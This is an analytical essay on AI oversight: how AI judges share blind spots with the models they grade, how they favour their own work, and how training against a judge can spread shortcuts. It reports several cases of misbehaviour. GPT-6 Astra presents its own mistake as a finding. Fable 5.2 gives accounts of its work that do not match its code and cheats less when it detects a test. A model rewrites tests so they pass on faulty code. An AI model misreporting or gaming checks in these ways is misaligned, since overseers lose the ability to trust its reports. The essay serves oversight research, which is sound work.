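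*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. It compares how often the models give the same answer with how often two independent models with the same accuracies would. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent models would. For two equally accurate judges that choose between two verdicts, the score equals *ρ* if it is calculated from their final verdicts alone.

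The researchers had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult exam questions. The judges had no answer key, so they had to rely on what they knew. Every judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to its own. More accurate models also resemble a good judge more closely, so the researchers controlled for accuracy. This weakened the relationship, but it remained for all nine judges, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65.

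For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B ranked two models in the wrong order when it judged their answers. It rated 71 percent of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct, and 67 percent of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, where the researchers had the right answers, the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and Llama 51 percent.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of about the same accuracy from different developers and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They warn that people may come to rely on AI judges just as the judges start to share blind spots.

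*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same for larger sets of models. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched 33 percent of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent for random choices.

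These percentages can't be used as *ρ* in the formula above, because they measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Random guessing is also a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would tend to choose them too. Where the leaderboard's answer key is wrong, good models will agree on an answer that is marked as an error. As models improve, such cases make up a larger share of their remaining "errors", which may explain part of the trend in both studies.

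Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are at least a year and a half old. The closest evidence about judging conduct comes from TRACE. Three leading judges from different companies agreed on about nine in ten of its transcripts, even though they missed many of the reward hacks.

### Mixing model families

Using a judge from a different company may do little to avoid shared errors. On the 71-model leaderboard, Kim and colleagues estimated that two models from the same company agreed on their wrong answers only 2.2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. On the larger leaderboard, a shared company added 6.6 points and a shared architecture another 7.6. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public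 connection between them.

Kim and colleagues also graded models using another model's answers as the key. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted any mistake it shared with them. This effect was often greater for models from the same company. The judge underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. A judge from another family would still underrate more accurate models. The researchers recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it grades, using cases with known answers.

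Using a different model helps when it makes different mistakes. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels supplied by weaker ones and found that the stronger models improved most on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. A team choosing a second judge could therefore check which known cases each candidate misses, instead of relying on who made it.

Giving the second judge different evidence may be more useful. For example, the judge that reviewed Claude Mythos 5's attacks on real systems flagged far more of them when it wasn't shown the agent's reasoning. Switching to another company's model might not have had as large an effect, because that model could have accepted the same reasoning. Two unrelated models can also easily make the same wrong guess if the developers' decision is recorded only in an old discussion that neither is shown, as with the LookupDict class.

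### Models that prefer their own work

An agent shares the most errors with a judge that is a copy of the same model. If the agent misread its task, the judge may misread it too. This may be one reason the models in the July 2026 study missed so many faults in their own programs.

A model may also favor its own work over somebody else's. This preference can be justified, because the model's work is sometimes better. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the models preferred their own output to human work that was better. If Epoch is right about which work was better, quality can't explain the preference.

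According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater ability did not reduce the models' bias in judging themselves and could make it worse.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of tests in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had to run a pilot study of other models. It gave them too small a budget of text to work with, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. These failures were an unintended result of GPT-6 Astra's own mistake, but it presented them as a key finding about what the models could do. A second copy of GPT-6 Astra that read only the final report would have had little reason to doubt that finding.

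### Training for the judge's approval

So far, the judge's errors have stayed the same while the agent worked. If developers also use the judge's verdicts to train the agent, the agent can learn to produce more of whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

Suppose an agent takes a certain shortcut in 1 run out of 1,000, and the judge always mistakes it for proper work. In the other 999 runs, the agent tries to do the job. The tasks are hard, so it succeeds half the time. The judge approves the successes and rejects the failures, so at this point it is right 99.9 percent of the time.

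Now suppose that each round of training changes how common each approach is in proportion to how often the judge approves it. The judge always approves the shortcut and approves honest work half the time, so the odds of the agent taking the shortcut double with every round. They start at 1 to 999 and reach 1,024 to 999 after ten rounds. The agent then takes the shortcut in about 51 percent of runs, and the judge is wrong about more than half of what it reviews, even though the judge itself has not changed.

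Real training is messier than this example, and developers with a second way to check the work would probably notice the shortcut long before it became that common. But the example shows why a judge's accuracy on a benchmark is a poor guide to its accuracy once a model has trained against it. The shortcut can spread even if the agent doesn't understand the judge or want to deceive it.

A milder form of this can occur without any training. When Charoosaei and colleagues had a model revise its tests until they passed on faulty code, many of the resulting tests required the faulty behavior, though some may have required it before any revision.

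People can also search for a judge's blind spots deliberately. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI produced harder training examples for a model reviewer. It paid contractors to insert bugs into programs and check that the reviewer missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Both the model and the researchers found these bugs noticeably subtler. An agent rewarded for passing review is under similar pressure to find bugs that the reviewer misses, but nobody keeps a record of the ones it hides.

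An agent could learn to describe its work in a way that satisfies whoever checks it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a tentative post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) describes testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that invite cheating. Automatic graders flagged some runs. After skimming them, peralice first assumed that the graders had bugs, because the model's account of its solutions sounded honest. On closer inspection, peralice found that the graders were right, because the numbers the model claimed to have used differed from those in its code, and the difference affected what the code did.

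The post doesn't examine how Fable 5.2 was trained, so training against a judge may not be the cause. But it shows how a second check can fail when it relies on the agent's own summary. If peralice had trusted that summary, correct alarms would have been recorded as false, and someone trying to fix the graders might have stopped them from raising those alarms.

The same post gives another reason to doubt error rates measured in tests. On one task, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 percent of runs. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior cut this to 7 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. If an agent behaves better when it recognizes a test, tests will underestimate the base rate of unintended actions in ordinary work.

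### Checking a reviewer that shares a model with the author

OpenAI faces this risk with Codex, its programming agent, because the same underlying model writes and reviews code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues say they watch for signs that the model has learned to game or avoid its own checks, but acknowledge that they have no clean, direct way to measure this.

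Trębacz and colleagues compare the reviewer's comments on code written by Codex and code written by people. The reviewer commented on 36 percent of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46 percent of those comments led to a code change. For pull requests written by people, 53 percent of comments led to a change. The researchers consider these rates similar enough to suggest that oversight isn't weakening meaningfully.

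The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. If Codex had learned to write faults that its reviewer can't detect, the reviewer wouldn't comment on them, and they wouldn't affect either percentage. The seven-point gap could have several causes, including people being less inclined to correct code they didn't write.

A second test used problems that people had confirmed in OpenAI's own code. The reviewer found a consistently larger share of them in code written by people than in code written by Codex. Codex's mistakes may simply be harder to find, but the same gap would appear if Codex and the reviewer shared blind spots. The test includes only problems that people had noticed, so it can't reveal faults that both they and the reviewer missed.

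OpenAI separates the judge it trains against from the one it gives to developers. The training judge can be allowed many false alarms because no person has to read them, and it can use extra information about what the task requires. The developers' judge often has to infer their intentions from incomplete descriptions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy one of these judges might learn overly cautious or stylized habits that make it worse at the other job.

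### What an imperfect reviewer adds

An imperfect judge can still be useful, because the alternative is often a person who misses more. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues compared human reviewers with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs deliberately inserted into the code than the human reviewers did, though they were contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. When the mistakes were ChatGPT's own, other contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63 percent of the time.

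CriticGPT also invented many more bugs than people did. When contractors started from its comments and could delete or edit them, their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. The contractors often removed comments but seldom added any, so they mainly improved the precision of its reviews.

In another experiment, CriticGPT reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that one reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second reviewer who read the criticism lowered the rating substantially in 24 percent of cases. Second reviewers who saw no criticism did so for 6 percent of "flawless" answers. CriticGPT was evidently good at picking answers that deserved a second review, although some reviewers may have lowered a rating because the criticism sounded convincing. In the other 76 percent of cases, the problem was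 either not real or too minor to matter much.

These programs were short, and the person who inserted a bug knew exactly what was wrong. The experiments therefore measured how well reviewers find a known defect. They provide little evidence about cases where people could disagree about what the program should do.

The later Codex reviewer can read a whole project and run its code, which raised fewer false alarms and caught more serious problems than showing a model only the proposed change. By October 2025, it was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall for precision, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want it to make the comments with the highest value of

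P(correct) × harm avoided − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × damage from a false alarm

By this formula, the right balance depends on what is at stake. In the earlier case of a million actions, about 1 alarm in 106 was right. Even if a false alarm did nothing worse than waste the time spent checking it, raising such alarms would be worthwhile only if the harm prevented by catching one unintended action outweighed the time spent checking 106 alarms. That could be true of an agent that might delete a customer database, but hardly of one that might misspell a comment.

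Inside OpenAI, developers respond to 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments by changing the code. This rate can differ from the reviewer's precision, because a developer may make a harmless change just to satisfy the reviewer or ignore a correct comment about something unimportant. The company also says fewer of its merged changes have needed later bug fixes, but it gives no figures and had no comparison group, so other improvements could be responsible. The maintainers of curl provided a stricter measure for Anthropic's scanner by stating whether each of its reports was right.

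Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because a team may treat a clean review as a guarantee. Suppose a developer working alone catches 70 percent of bugs and a model catches 50 percent. If their misses are independent and the developer reviews as carefully as before, together they catch 1 − 0.3 × 0.5, or 85 percent. If the developer stops reviewing changes in which the model finds nothing, the pair may catch little more than the model's 50 percent, which is worse than the developer did alone. For the pair to catch more than 70 percent, the developer must catch more than 40 percent of the bugs that the model misses, which is harder when the two tend to miss the same ones.
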